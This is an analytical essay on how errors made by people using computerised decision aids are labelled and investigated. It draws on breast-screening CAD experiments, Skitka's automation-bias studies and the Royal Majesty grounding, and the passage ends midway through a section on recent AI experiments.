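# Classifying operator errors with computerised decision support: causes, labels and corrective action

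## Decision aids, the errors people make with them, and the words used for those errors

A decision aid is a computer system that gives a person alerts, filtered information or advice and leaves the decision to that person. A spell-checker is a simple example. Other aids warn pilots and drivers of possible collisions, filter the alarms in an industrial control room, or sound an alarm when a hospital patient's pulse or blood pressure leaves its normal range. The person who uses the aid to make decisions, called the operator, can still look at the raw data and may disregard the aid's output.

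Organisations introduce decision aids to reduce human error, and often succeed. But operators also make errors with an aid that they would not have made alone. A radar operator may overlook an object that the software failed to highlight, though he would have spotted it on a plain screen. A pilot may follow a warning that the other instruments contradict. Accident investigators and psychologists tend to label these errors "complacency", "over-reliance" or "automation bias". Organisations need to know whether those labels identify causes or only describe what happened, because an organisation that mistakes the cause of an error may well change the wrong thing.

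### Computer-aided detection in breast screening

In breast screening, expert clinicians known as readers look for signs of cancer in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts, and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses the same images and marks areas that might be cancerous. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their own case study of such a tool. Its marks directed the reader's attention to a spot but gave no diagnosis, so the reader still had to judge what was there and decide whether to recall the woman.

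As a safeguard, the procedure for using the tool said that a reader who had decided to recall a woman before seeing the marks was not to change that decision afterwards. In principle, the marks could therefore add recalls but never remove one, so the designers expected the tool to prevent some missed cancers and cause none. That reasoning holds only if the reader's own examination is as thorough and cautious as it would be without the tool. Experiments by Alberdi and colleagues suggest that this is not always the case, since some readers made more errors on some cases with the tool than without it.

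In breast screening with a computer aid, the target is the thing that calls for action, here a cancer. A cue is a feature of the raw data that may or may not indicate a target, such as a cluster of bright specks on the film, and telling the difference takes skill. A prompt is the mark the aid places on a possible target. If the tool leaves a cancer unmarked, that is a false negative, and if it marks healthy tissue, that is a false positive. A reader makes a false negative error by failing to recall a woman with cancer, and a false positive error by recalling a woman without it. The terms also apply to the reader and tool together, whose error counts can differ a good deal from the tool's alone, because a cancer the tool misses does no harm if the reader finds it anyway.

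Sensitivity is the share of targets that the tool or the reader reports, and specificity is the share of non-targets that are not reported. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 women come for screening and 10 have cancer. If the tool marks the films of 9 of the 10, its sensitivity is 90%. If it leaves the films of 792 of the 990 healthy women unmarked, its specificity is 80%, and it puts false prompts on the films of the other 198. The reader sees prompts on the films of 207 women, of whom 9, or one in 23, have cancer. Of the 793 women whose films have no prompts, one has cancer.

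Both figures look respectable for the tool, but most of its prompts are false because cancer is rare among the women who attend screening. The absence of a prompt is almost always correct. A reader who uses the tool for some months will notice both patterns. The reader also can't avoid the risk of missing a cancer by recalling every woman who might conceivably have one, because a screening programme can handle only a limited number of recalls.

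The same prompt can be classed as correct or incorrect depending on whether the analyst counts by woman or by area of the film. A tool may mark a harmless spot on a film that has a cancer somewhere else. This is a correct prompt if the analyst counts by woman, because the woman has cancer, but a missed cancer and a false prompt if the analyst counts by area.

### Names for the errors

Skitka distinguishes two errors in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on several years of experiments with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. A reader who misses a cancer that was visible on the film but not marked by the aid may have made an omission error.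 One who recalls a healthy woman because of a false prompt, when the film gave no other reason to, has made a commission error.

An experiment in the report shows the two in practice. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six. Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the monitor recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on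 average, and only one student never followed any of them.

Students with the monitor still did better overall, because it helped on the many occasions when it was right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Those who had the monitor did not think it was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, but Mosier and colleagues had already found both kinds of error among pilots in a simulated flight.

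Skitka's definition of the omission error uses the word "because" and so includes a cause, but the experimenters scored only a missing response to an event that the monitor had not announced. The causal claim was justified because students who worked without a monitor faced the same six events and hardly missed any. An investigator looking into one missed cancer has the missing response but no such comparison group. The experiment had no comparison group for commission errors either, since nobody can follow a false directive from an aid that is not there.

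Another pair of terms comes from Joachim Meyer, who studied how people respond to hazard warnings. According to Alberdi and colleagues, he uses "compliance" to mean acting because the aid warns, and "reliance" to mean taking no action because the aid indicates that all is well. Neither term implies a mistake. In the invented figures above, a reader who cleared every unmarked film would be right 792 times out of 793. Alberdi and colleagues link these terms to the types of error by saying that "undue" compliance leads to commission errors and "undue" reliance to omission errors.

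In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed a broader scheme that sorts how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that the operator voluntarily switches the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on it, which can cause monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. These multiply when designers set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the target is. The 198 false prompts are an example of this problem. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it.

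| What the aid does | What the operator does | Compliance and reliance | Omission and commission | Misuse and disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where there is no target | Acts on the prompt | Undue compliance | Commission error | Misuse |
| Gives no prompt although there is a target | Takes no action | Undue reliance | Omission error | Misuse |
| Prompts at a real target | Ignores the prompt | Failure to comply | No term | Disuse |

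The table has no row for abuse because abuse describes a decision that someone made before the operator started work. Theентries in each row also correspond less exactly than the table suggests. A missed cancer that the aid did not mark belongs in the middle row only if the absence of a prompt contributed to the miss. A reader who would have overlooked the cancer anyway was not relying on the aid. In Skitka's experiment, the other information came from a gauge that was always right and easy to read. In screening, it comes from the film, where the sign of cancer may be faint, so it is much harder to say that the reader had good evidence and disregarded it.

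### Where the labels came from

"Complacency" is the oldest of the three main labels, and it entered this field partly as a category for coding incident reports. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes the 1976 coding manual of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American scheme that collects incident reports from pilots and others. The manual defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981 Earl Wiener, an aviation human factors researcher, described it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". His paper "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" proposed research into complacency as a basis for countermeasures. By then the word was common in incident reports and accident analyses.

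In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats on the wings, and the warning system that should have alerted them did not work. According to Prinzel, the official investigators attributed the accident to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist and cited the warning system's failure as a contributing factor. Drawing on a later book by Charles Billings, Prinzel adds that the crew's "complacent reliance" on the automation was partly to blame. Unlike the failure to use the checklist, complacent reliance is an interpretation of why the crew acted as they did.

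Definitions of complacency differ even on what the complacent person is satisfied with. In the reporting system's manual, it was the state of the aircraft. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, describes a person who is satisfied with their own performance and unaware of danger. It also notes that some people dispute the use of the term at all.

"Over-reliance" became an established term largely because Parasuraman and Riley used it to define misuse. The word implies some standard for how much reliance is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance on language models, the systems behind chatbots, as reliance beyond a model's warranted capabilities. They stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling or an attitude, and so differs from trust. In their account,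 it is usually a commission error, such as a programmer accepting suggested code that contains a security flaw. Alberdi and colleagues, writing about alerting tools, were mostly concerned with omission errors.

The term "automation bias" comes from Mosier and Skitka's work in the late 1990s, first with pilots and then with students. Researchers studied it separately from complacency until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, set out to explain both with one model of attention.

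All of these terms are still in use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It covers both omission and commission errors, without using those names, and mentions "reliance drills" that employers could use to check staff for over-reliance on AI. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held a favourable view of AI. The term "automation bias" is therefore applied to both reluctance to do extra work and a high opinion of AI, which are rather different things. Philosophers are also still working on the concept.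 *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) lists both a "cognitive heuristic account" and an "overtrust account" among its keywords.

Some of the labels are also used to define or explain one another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Ibrahim and colleagues report that some researchers explain over-reliance by mechanisms such as automation bias. Each statement is reasonable on its own, but combining them gives the circular explanation that people over-rely because they have a tendency to over-rely.

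### Description, label and cause

Alberdi and colleagues objected to these terms in 2009. They argued that using a word like "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding of the errors and their causes, which could lead to ineffective corrective action. Someone who attributes a missed target to complacency will naturally turn to training, or to a procedure that tells operators to take more care. Alberdi and colleagues hold that such measures address only some of the causes. They set out in a diagram several ways the same outward behaviour can arise, some of which do not require complacency and can occur even in people who distrust the aid.

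To judge that claim, it helps to distinguish between a description, a label and a cause. Suppose both the tool and the reader missed a woman's cancer. "The tool put no mark on the cancer, and the reader did not recall her" is a description, which the records can confirm. "Over-reliance" is a label. It may simply abbreviate the description, or it may add a judgement that the description does not support, such as that the reader was careless. A cause is whatever produced the miss. The reader may have cut the search short because no marks appeared, may have seen the cancer but thought it too slight to act on without a prompt beside it, or may have had too little time for this film after an afternoon of checking false prompts. An investigator who names any of these as the cause is claiming that the same reader, with the same film and no tool, would have recalled her.

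## Recording what happened before naming a cause

An investigator can test a claim about the cause of an error only if the first account of the error doesn't already assume a cause. A file that contains only the statement "the reader over-relied on the tool" lacks the facts someone else would need to check that judgement. A neutral record describes what the aid did, what the operator did and what else was happening, in words that people who favour different explanations would all accept.

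### What goes into the record

Seven fields cover most of the information needed for later analysis. The table shows them filled in for an invented case in which a reader using a CAD tool did not recall a woman with cancer for further assessment. The last column gives entries that sound factual but already name a cause or a fault.

| Field | Neutral entry | Entry that prejudges the cause |
|---|---|---|
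| What the aid showed, and when | At 15:42 the tool put two prompts on the left breast and none on the right | The tool distracted the reader |
| Whether the aid was right | Four months later a biopsy found cancer in the right breast | The tool caused the miss |
| Other information, and whether the operator could reach it in time | The full films were on the screen; the previous films were in an archive, ten minutes away | The signs were there for anyone to see |
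| What the operator looked at | Both breasts were on the screen for 50 seconds; no record of where the reader looked | The reader did not check the right breast |
| Any judgement formed before seeing the output | No record | The reader waited for the tool to decide |
| The action taken | The reader did not recall the woman | The reader relied on the tool |
| Competing tasks | Case 61 of 80 in the session; one telephone call during the case | The reader was tired and careless |

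Some of the entries on the right may be true. The reader may well have been tired, for example, but fatigue is a finding that needs evidence beyond the number of cases in the session.

The second field is the only one that nobody could have filled in on the day. The investigator should date it and keep it separate, so that the biopsy result doesn't influence the description of the information available to the reader. The third field records both whether the information existed and whether the operator could have used it. A film in an archive ten minutes away doesn't help with a decision that takes one minute, and an entry that mentions only that the film existed makes the reader look negligent.

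An investigator can properly enter "no record" when information is missing. If the space is left empty, the investigator will be tempted to fill it later with whatever fits the explanation accepted by then. The operator's earlier judgement is the item most likely to be missing, since it often exists only in the operator's head. Alberdi and colleagues discuss a procedure in which readers log a provisional decision before they see the prompts. They treat it as a possible safeguard but warn that the extra step may add to time pressure. The log would also help an investigator. If a reader first decided to recall a woman and dropped the recall after seeing no prompt, the log would show the change. It would not show the prompts' influence on a reader who put off deciding until they appeared, and that reader might not know that they had made any difference.

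### Whether the aid was right and whether the operator agreed

Two of the fields, the aid's correctness and the operator's action, sort decisions into a simple grid.

| | Operator's decision agrees with the aid | Operator's decision departs from the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | Correct decision | Error, although the aid was right |
| **Aid wrong** | Error, of omission or commission | Usually a correct decision: the operator makes up for the aid's mistake |

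"Agrees" means only that the operator's decision matched the aid's output. They can match by coincidence, so an entry in the left column does not show that the operator relied on the aid.

People use "over-reliance" to mean the errors in the bottom left cell. An organisation that searches its files for over-reliance will miss the errors at the top right, where the aid was right and the operator still went wrong. Some of these are cases of ignored advice, in which a reader looks at a correct prompt and dismisses it. In others the reader hardly considers the prompt. Alberdi and colleagues describe a film with one correct prompt among many obviously false ones. The reader concludes that the prompts on this film have nothing to do with cancer and overlooks the correct one. Their breast-screening experiments support the wider point that operators can do worse with an aid than without it, even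 on cases where its output is correct. Over-reliance is the wrong label for these errors because the reader did not do what the aid suggested.

An error can fall in a different cell depending on whether the analyst counts by woman or by area. Suppose the tool marks only a harmless spot on a film with a cancer elsewhere, and the reader dismisses the spot and does not recall the woman. Counting by woman puts the error at the top right, while counting by area puts it in the cell for over-reliance. An analyst can count either way if the record gives the position of every prompt, but not if the only entry is "prompted: yes".

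### "Use error" and "user error"

Makers and regulators of medical devices use the term "use error", which is meant to keep the cause of an error open, instead of "user error", which implies that the person caused it. The term appears in IEC 62366-1, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes for manufacturers who design and test devices for safe use. Johner Institut, a German consultancy, explains that usability engineering aims to reduce errors that stem from poor usability, not to brand the user as the culprit.

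The American Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, gives non-binding advice on the subject in the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). A glossary entry, ACRP's *Device Use Error*, quotes its definition. A use error is something a user does, or a "lack of action", that departs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result meeting three conditions:

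1. It was different from the result the user expected.
2. It "was not caused solely by device failure".
3. It did or could result in harm.

The IEC's definition, according to MedDeviceGuide, likewise covers both action and lack of action, and turns on a result different from the one intended.

The FDA's definition does not mention attention, care or attitude. "Lack of action" covers the omission error, and "solely" allows for a device that was partly at fault. But the definition still includes a causal claim, because the action or inaction must have caused the result, and it must also differ from what the manufacturer expected. The designers of the screening tool expected readers to search each film as thoroughly as before. A reader who learns that unmarked films are almost always clear, and searches them less, departs from that expectation. This can count as a use error whether the reader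 was careless or the designers' expectation was unrealistic.

The change of word also affects who has to deal with the problem. In the IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), "normal use" consists of correct use and use errors, so a manufacturer must assess and reduce the risks from both. "Abnormal use", such as sabotage or reckless use, is a conscious and deliberate violation that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. An investigator who writes "reckless" in the record therefore places the event in a category whose risks the standard's process can identify but does not assess or reduce.

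The IEC acknowledges that manufacturers can control only some forms of incorrect use. Calling an event a "use error" doesn't clear the user of fault. It also doesn't guarantee a different response, since a committee can write "use error" on every form and still recommend retraining every time. The FDA lists a reduced need for training and retraining among the benefits of human factors work, which suggests that it wants manufacturers to look at design first.

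### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), lists the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system" first in its statement of probable cause. It then lists the company's failure to train its officers adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues that the ship was off course.

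The ship's autopilot took its position from a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver. Within about an hour of departure, the receiver's antenna cable came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a new position from an old one using compass heading and speed, without correcting for drift from wind and current. It marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot and the electronic map on the radar screen went on using the estimates as if they came from satellites, while wind and current pushed the ship westwards for more than a day.

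A separate alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Both now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

| Time | What the officers could see or hear | What investigators worked out later |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, about 13:00 | The receiver chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters; the main console did not change | The antenna had come loose and the receiver was estimating positions |
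| 10 June, 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar echo appeared where the map put the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes; glare hid the buoy itself | The echo probably came from another buoy, about 15 miles from the first |
| About 20:30 | The map had the ship on course; lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket |
| About 21:20 | The map had the ship passing the second buoy; nobody saw it, by eye or on radar | The buoy was more than 16 miles away |
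| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead; the map still had the ship on course | The ship was among the Nantucket shoals |

The other fields take some care to fill in. The ship carried a second position receiver, Loran-C, which used land-based radio stations and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. It was near the GPS receiver in the chart area, away from the console. The depth sounder could also have revealed the error, but its alarm was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the 3 metres usual at sea. According to the NTSB, an alarm set to 3 metres, or a depth reading on the console, might have alerted the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

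The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing further. When the master asked whether he had seen the second buoy, he said that he had. He later testified that this was untrue, and that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

Where the error falls on the grid depends on which piece of equipment counts as the aid. The map was wrong and the officers followed it, so that error belongs at the bottom left. The letters on the GPS receiver were a correct warning, but the officers did not act on them for about 34 hours, so that error belongs at the top right. "Overreliance" fairly describes how the officers treated the map, but not how they treated the letters.

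### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who reads the table's last column first will find the officers' conduct baffling because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The red lights look like a warning to a reader who knows they were on Nantucket, but an officer who believed the island was some 30 miles away couldn't place them.

In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) examine the same events from the crew's point of view and ask why each action made sense to the person who took it, given what that person knew and was trying to do. They distinguish between data that can be shown afterwards to have been available and data that was observable at the time. The letters "DR" were available throughout, but they were about one-sixth the size of the position figures beside them, on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge.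 The officers went there every hour to copy down a position, which looked the same as ever. The NTSB accepted that they had read the figures without attending to the letters, and called their monitoring "deficient". The physical facts are not in dispute, but calling the monitoring deficient compares it with a standard and does not explain why three trained people missed the same thing.

The rereading also explains why the officers trusted a steady map. In earlier months the GPS signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes, which made the map jump about and usually set off the position alarm. The officers had learned to expect these signs when the data was bad, but on this voyage the bad data produced neither.

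Lützhöft and Dekker go too far, though, in concluding that the warnings were overlooked because there were none. Lookouts reported the red lights aloud. The master's standing orders required officers to report a buoy that failed to appear, and the second officer had sighted the buoys on previous trips, both by eye and by radar. The rereading suggests that, to him, saying the ship had passed the buoy may have meant much the same as saying it had passed the buoy's position. That is possible, and his remark about the GPS gives it some support, but he may also have wanted to avoid an awkward conversation with the master. A neutral record would contain only "did not see the buoy; told the master he had seen it".

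The complaint that accident reports end up blaming people's motivation is only partly fair to the NTSB's report on this grounding. The NTSB wrote many pages about the equipment and the training. It also judged that the second officer acted reasonably when he didn't respond to radio calls from a fishing boat that gave the ship's true position, because he believed he was about 17 miles from there. In that passage the investigators kept to what he knew at the time. They were less consistent about the missing buoy and the red lights, where they listed the checks that would have revealed the error. Such a list is useful for preventing another grounding, but it is poor evidence of what the officer had reason to suspect. A sympathetic account is open to a similar objection, because its writers also know the outcome and can usually find a reason why each step seemed sensible.

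### What the logs keep

Investigators could date the GPS failure closely because an automatic logger at the back of the bridge recorded course and speed from the GPS receiver, although nobody was checking it for signs of failure. The logger's last plausible entry was at 13:09 on the first day. From 13:11 it repeated two impossible courses and a fixed speed of 12.7 knots, while a separate course recorder showed the ship holding a heading of about 336 degrees. The receiver therefore lost the satellites for good within three minutes of the 13:09 entry.

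No instrument recorded what the officers looked at, so the investigators relied largely on testimony. The chief officer said he had compared the positions from the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably well over ten miles off course, and the investigators found no sign that Loran-C was faulty. They concluded that the officers had not been making deliberate cross-checks. The chief officer may have misread the figures, misremembered them or not looked, and no log shows which. The depth sounder's recorder, which would have kept a trace of the shallows the ship crossed, was off.

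The same pattern is likely wherever a computer keeps the log. The computer can easily store its own output and the operator's final entry, because both pass through it. It does not automatically capture where the operator looked, what the operator thought before the output appeared or who was on the telephone at the time. Unless someone designs a way to record these details, people have to fill them in from memory when they already know how the case turned out.

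The logs required by the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would provide only part of the record. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, and other articles require those logs to be kept for at least six months. That is short for an error such as a missed cancer, which may not be discovered until the next screening. The Act mostly describes the purposes of the logs and specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

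An investigator with such a log could tell when the system produced a match and who checked it. The list doesn't require a record of what those people looked at, or what they thought before they saw the match. It also doesn't require the system to keep inputs that produced no match, so when the system misses a wanted person and the operator does nothing, the image an investigator would most want to see may be gone.

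## Testing whether the aid made the decision worse

Even a complete record of a missed cancer can't show what the reader would have done without the tool. The reader has already seen the prompts, and a fresh reading a month later is a separate decision that might differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. Experimenters therefore compare groups of decisions, as Skitka did with her students. They ask people to decide the same cases, or cases of similar difficulty, with and without the aid.

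The cases need to match because computers and people often fail on the same ones. Suppose readers using a tool miss 60% of the cancers it leaves unmarked and 15% of those it marks. The missing prompts may have misled them, or the unmarked cancers may have been harder to see. A faint cancer in dense tissue is hard for software and radiologists alike, so the readers might have missed just as many on their own. Showing the unmarked cancers to readers who don't have the tool would distinguish the two explanations.

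### Sixty sets of films, with and without prompts

A British trial by Taylor and colleagues (2004) tested R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool. Fifty readers examined 180 cases twice, once with the tool's prompts and once without. On average the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues wanted to use the trial's data to model how often reader and tool would fail together, but the tool had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), they assembled a new set of 60 cases with more of the tool's failures. In the 30 cases with cancer, the tool had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

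Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set of films with the tool's prompts. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, whereas readers using the tool in the trial had recalled 76%. Either the tool had misled them or the films were unusually hard. To find out which, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to examine the same films without prompts, and these readers recalled 68%.

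| Cases | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women, films marked | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women, films unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Even readers without the tool fell short of the roughly 80% that is usual in practice, so the films were hard. Readers with the tool did worse, especially on the unmarked cancers.

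Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the second group looked at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and in several cases couldn't see the cancer even with a magnifying glass. The researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible and set them aside. Readers with the tool had recalled 61% of the remaining 24, and readers without it 73%. For the five remaining unmarked cancers, the figures were 33% and 54%. For the nine with misplaced marks, they were 55% and 67%. All three differences were statistically significant.

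On average, readers without the tool recalled 68% of the 30 women (about 20) and 73% of the remaining 24 (between 17 and 18). They must therefore have recalled nearly three of the six women whose cancers the senior readers had judged invisible, while readers with the tool recalled about one. Either the senior readers underestimated how visible these cancers were, or their colleagues recalled the women because of something else on the film.

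The group without the tool also recalled more healthy women, 14% against 10%. Readers who are more willing to recall women will catch more cancers, with or without a tool, so this may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because subtracting the recall rate for healthy women from the rate for women with cancer still leaves 42 percentage points for the group with the tool and 54 for the group without. The tool may also have made readers less willing to recall women, if an unmarked film reassured them.

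### Weaknesses of the comparison

The researchers could not randomly assign readers to work with or without the tool, because they planned the second experiment only after seeing the result of the first. They considered the two groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. The group with the tool did worse even though it was better qualified on paper.

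The results for the ten correctly marked cancers give more reason for doubt. Readers with the tool did worse on these too, by nine points. The difference was not significant and may be chance, but a missing or misplaced prompt can't explain it. Slightly weaker readers in the group with the tool could. If the same nine-point difference applied to every cancer, the tool's failures would account for only 12 of the 21 points on the unmarked cancers and 3 of the 12 on those with misplaced marks.

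The mix of cases was artificial too. Half the women had cancer, and the tool had missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with roughly 30% in the trial. Both groups saw the same films, so the number of cancers can't explain why their results differed. The tool's failure rate is more of a problem, because the readers knew from the trial that the tool was very sensitive, and the researchers deliberately didn't tell them it would do worse this time. Only ten readers answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial.

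The experiment therefore measured what happens when a tool performs much worse than its users have learned to expect. That could happen in a clinic, perhaps after a change of software or patients, but it isn't typical of ordinary use. The comparison of 33% with 54% is also based on five cancers, and another five might have given a different result.

### How many of the misses did the tool cause?

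This calculation assumes, for now, that the two groups of readers were equally good. The 20 readers with the tool each assessed five unmarked cancers and missed the cancer in 67 of these 100 decisions. At the rate of the readers without the tool, they would have missed it in 46. The excess is 21, or 31% of the 67 misses. For the cancers with misplaced marks, there were 45 misses per 100 decisions with the tool and 33 without, an excess of 12, or 27% of the 45.

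It is tempting to conclude that the tool caused 31% of the misses on unmarked cancers, but the excess is a net figure. A tool can make some decisions worse and others better, and a comparison of totals gives only the difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, set this out in a short derivation. A decision is "aided" if the reader recalls the cancer only with the tool, and "hindered" if the reader recalls it only without. The decisions that are correct either way count equally on both sides and cancel out:

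P(correct with the tool) − P(correct without it) = P(aided) − P(hindered)

Here the left side is 33% minus 54%, or −21 points. So there were 21 more hindered decisions than aided ones, but the equation doesn't give the number of either. Three different situations would all produce the observed totals:

| Per 100 decisions on unmarked cancers | Tool prevented no misses | Tool prevented 10 misses | Tool prevented 33 misses |
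|---|---|---|---|
| Missed with or without the tool | 46 | 36 | 13 |
| Missed only with the tool | 21 | 31 | 54 |
| Found only with the tool | 0 | 10 | 33 |
| Found with or without the tool | 33 | 23 | 0 |
| Share of the 67 misses that the tool caused | 31% | 46% | 81% |

Every column has 67 misses with the tool and 46 without it. The last column is the arithmetical limit and is not at all plausible, because it means that no reader would have found any of these cancers both with and without the tool. But the tool could have prevented some misses, even on films it left blank. A reader who distrusts the tool might search a blank film harder than usual, or recall the woman because of some other spot. On this reasoning, if the groups of readers were equally good, the tool caused at least 31% of the misses made with it, and possibly more. If the readers with the tool were weaker to begin with,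 the share may be lower.

The calculation also doesn't identify which misses the tool caused. All 67 records show a cancer, no prompts and no recall. Giving any one miss a 31% chance of having been caused by the tool assumes that the tool prevented no misses and that this miss is typical of the 67. The tool is more likely to have caused the miss if almost every reader finds that cancer without it than if most readers miss it.

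Readers are also inconsistent. In the trial by Taylor and colleagues, about 28% of decisions differed between a reader's two readings of the same case. The prompts may have caused some of these changes, and others were probably chance, but we can't separate the two because nobody in the trial read the films twice without the tool. There may be no definite answer to what an inconsistent reader would have done without the prompts. At most, we could say that they lowered the reader's chance of recalling the woman from, say, 70% to 50%.

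### Help and harm behind an average of zero

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the trial using this idea of a changing chance. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They scored each reader's ability as the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalled, minus the share of healthy women recalled. A perfect reader would score 1 and one who recalled women at random would score 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used a statistical model (logistic regression) to estimate the chance that a reader of given ability would recall a cancer of given difficulty, with and without the tool. The difference was the tool's estimated effect.

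The trial's average of no effect combined gains for some readers with losses for others. With the tool, the 44 less able readers recalled the 45 easier cancers slightly more often, by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most able readers recalled the 15 difficult cancers less often, by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The gain comes to about 32 extra recalls over nearly 2,000 decisions, and the loss to about 13 fewer over about 90. Without the tool, the six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers 29%. A fall of 14.5 points would take the six to about 26%, eliminating their advantage.

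This analysis was exploratory. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, and the harmful effect depends on six people. Regression to the mean may also have contributed to that effect. The six best performers in one session tend to be people who were having a good day, and they will probably do worse in another session whatever tool they use. The researchers thought this had little influence, because ability was only weakly related to the share of cancers a reader recalled. Regression to the mean would also work in the opposite direction for the cancers. Those that readers missed most often without the tool should have looked easier the second time, but they did not look easier to the ablest readers.

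An earlier reanalysis gives some independent support. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) re-examined 2,889 of the trial's paper reports, on which readers had marked each spot that concerned them. They scored readers and spots on both sessions combined to avoid regression to the mean. The best 10 to 20% of readers still seemed to do worse with the tool on moderately difficult cancers, even when it had marked them correctly. Across all readers, the tool raised the chance of judging a correctly marked cancer suspicious by 2.0 percentage points, and lowered it by 3.7 points for cancers without a correct mark. The average change was close to zero.

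The paper reports also showed that some decisions were correct by luck. In 13.5% of the recalls on the less obvious cancers, the reader had recalled a woman with cancer because of a spot that was not the cancer. These count as successes when results are counted by woman. There were 196 of these recalls with the tool and 196 without, but only 78 involved the same reader and the same woman both times, so the equal totals don't mean that the decisions stayed the same.

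### Experiments with current AI

Readers in these experiments viewed films on a light box and prompts on a paper printout. The software is long out of date, so its error rates and effects can't be applied to present systems. More recent experimenters face the same problem of comparison and have dealt with it in several ways.

One approach is to record a person's judgement before they see any advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the specialists judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 aided decisions, the specialist switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Specialists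 corrected a wrong first judgement in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right one in 38. The researchers call the 38 cases automation bias, a rate of 7%.

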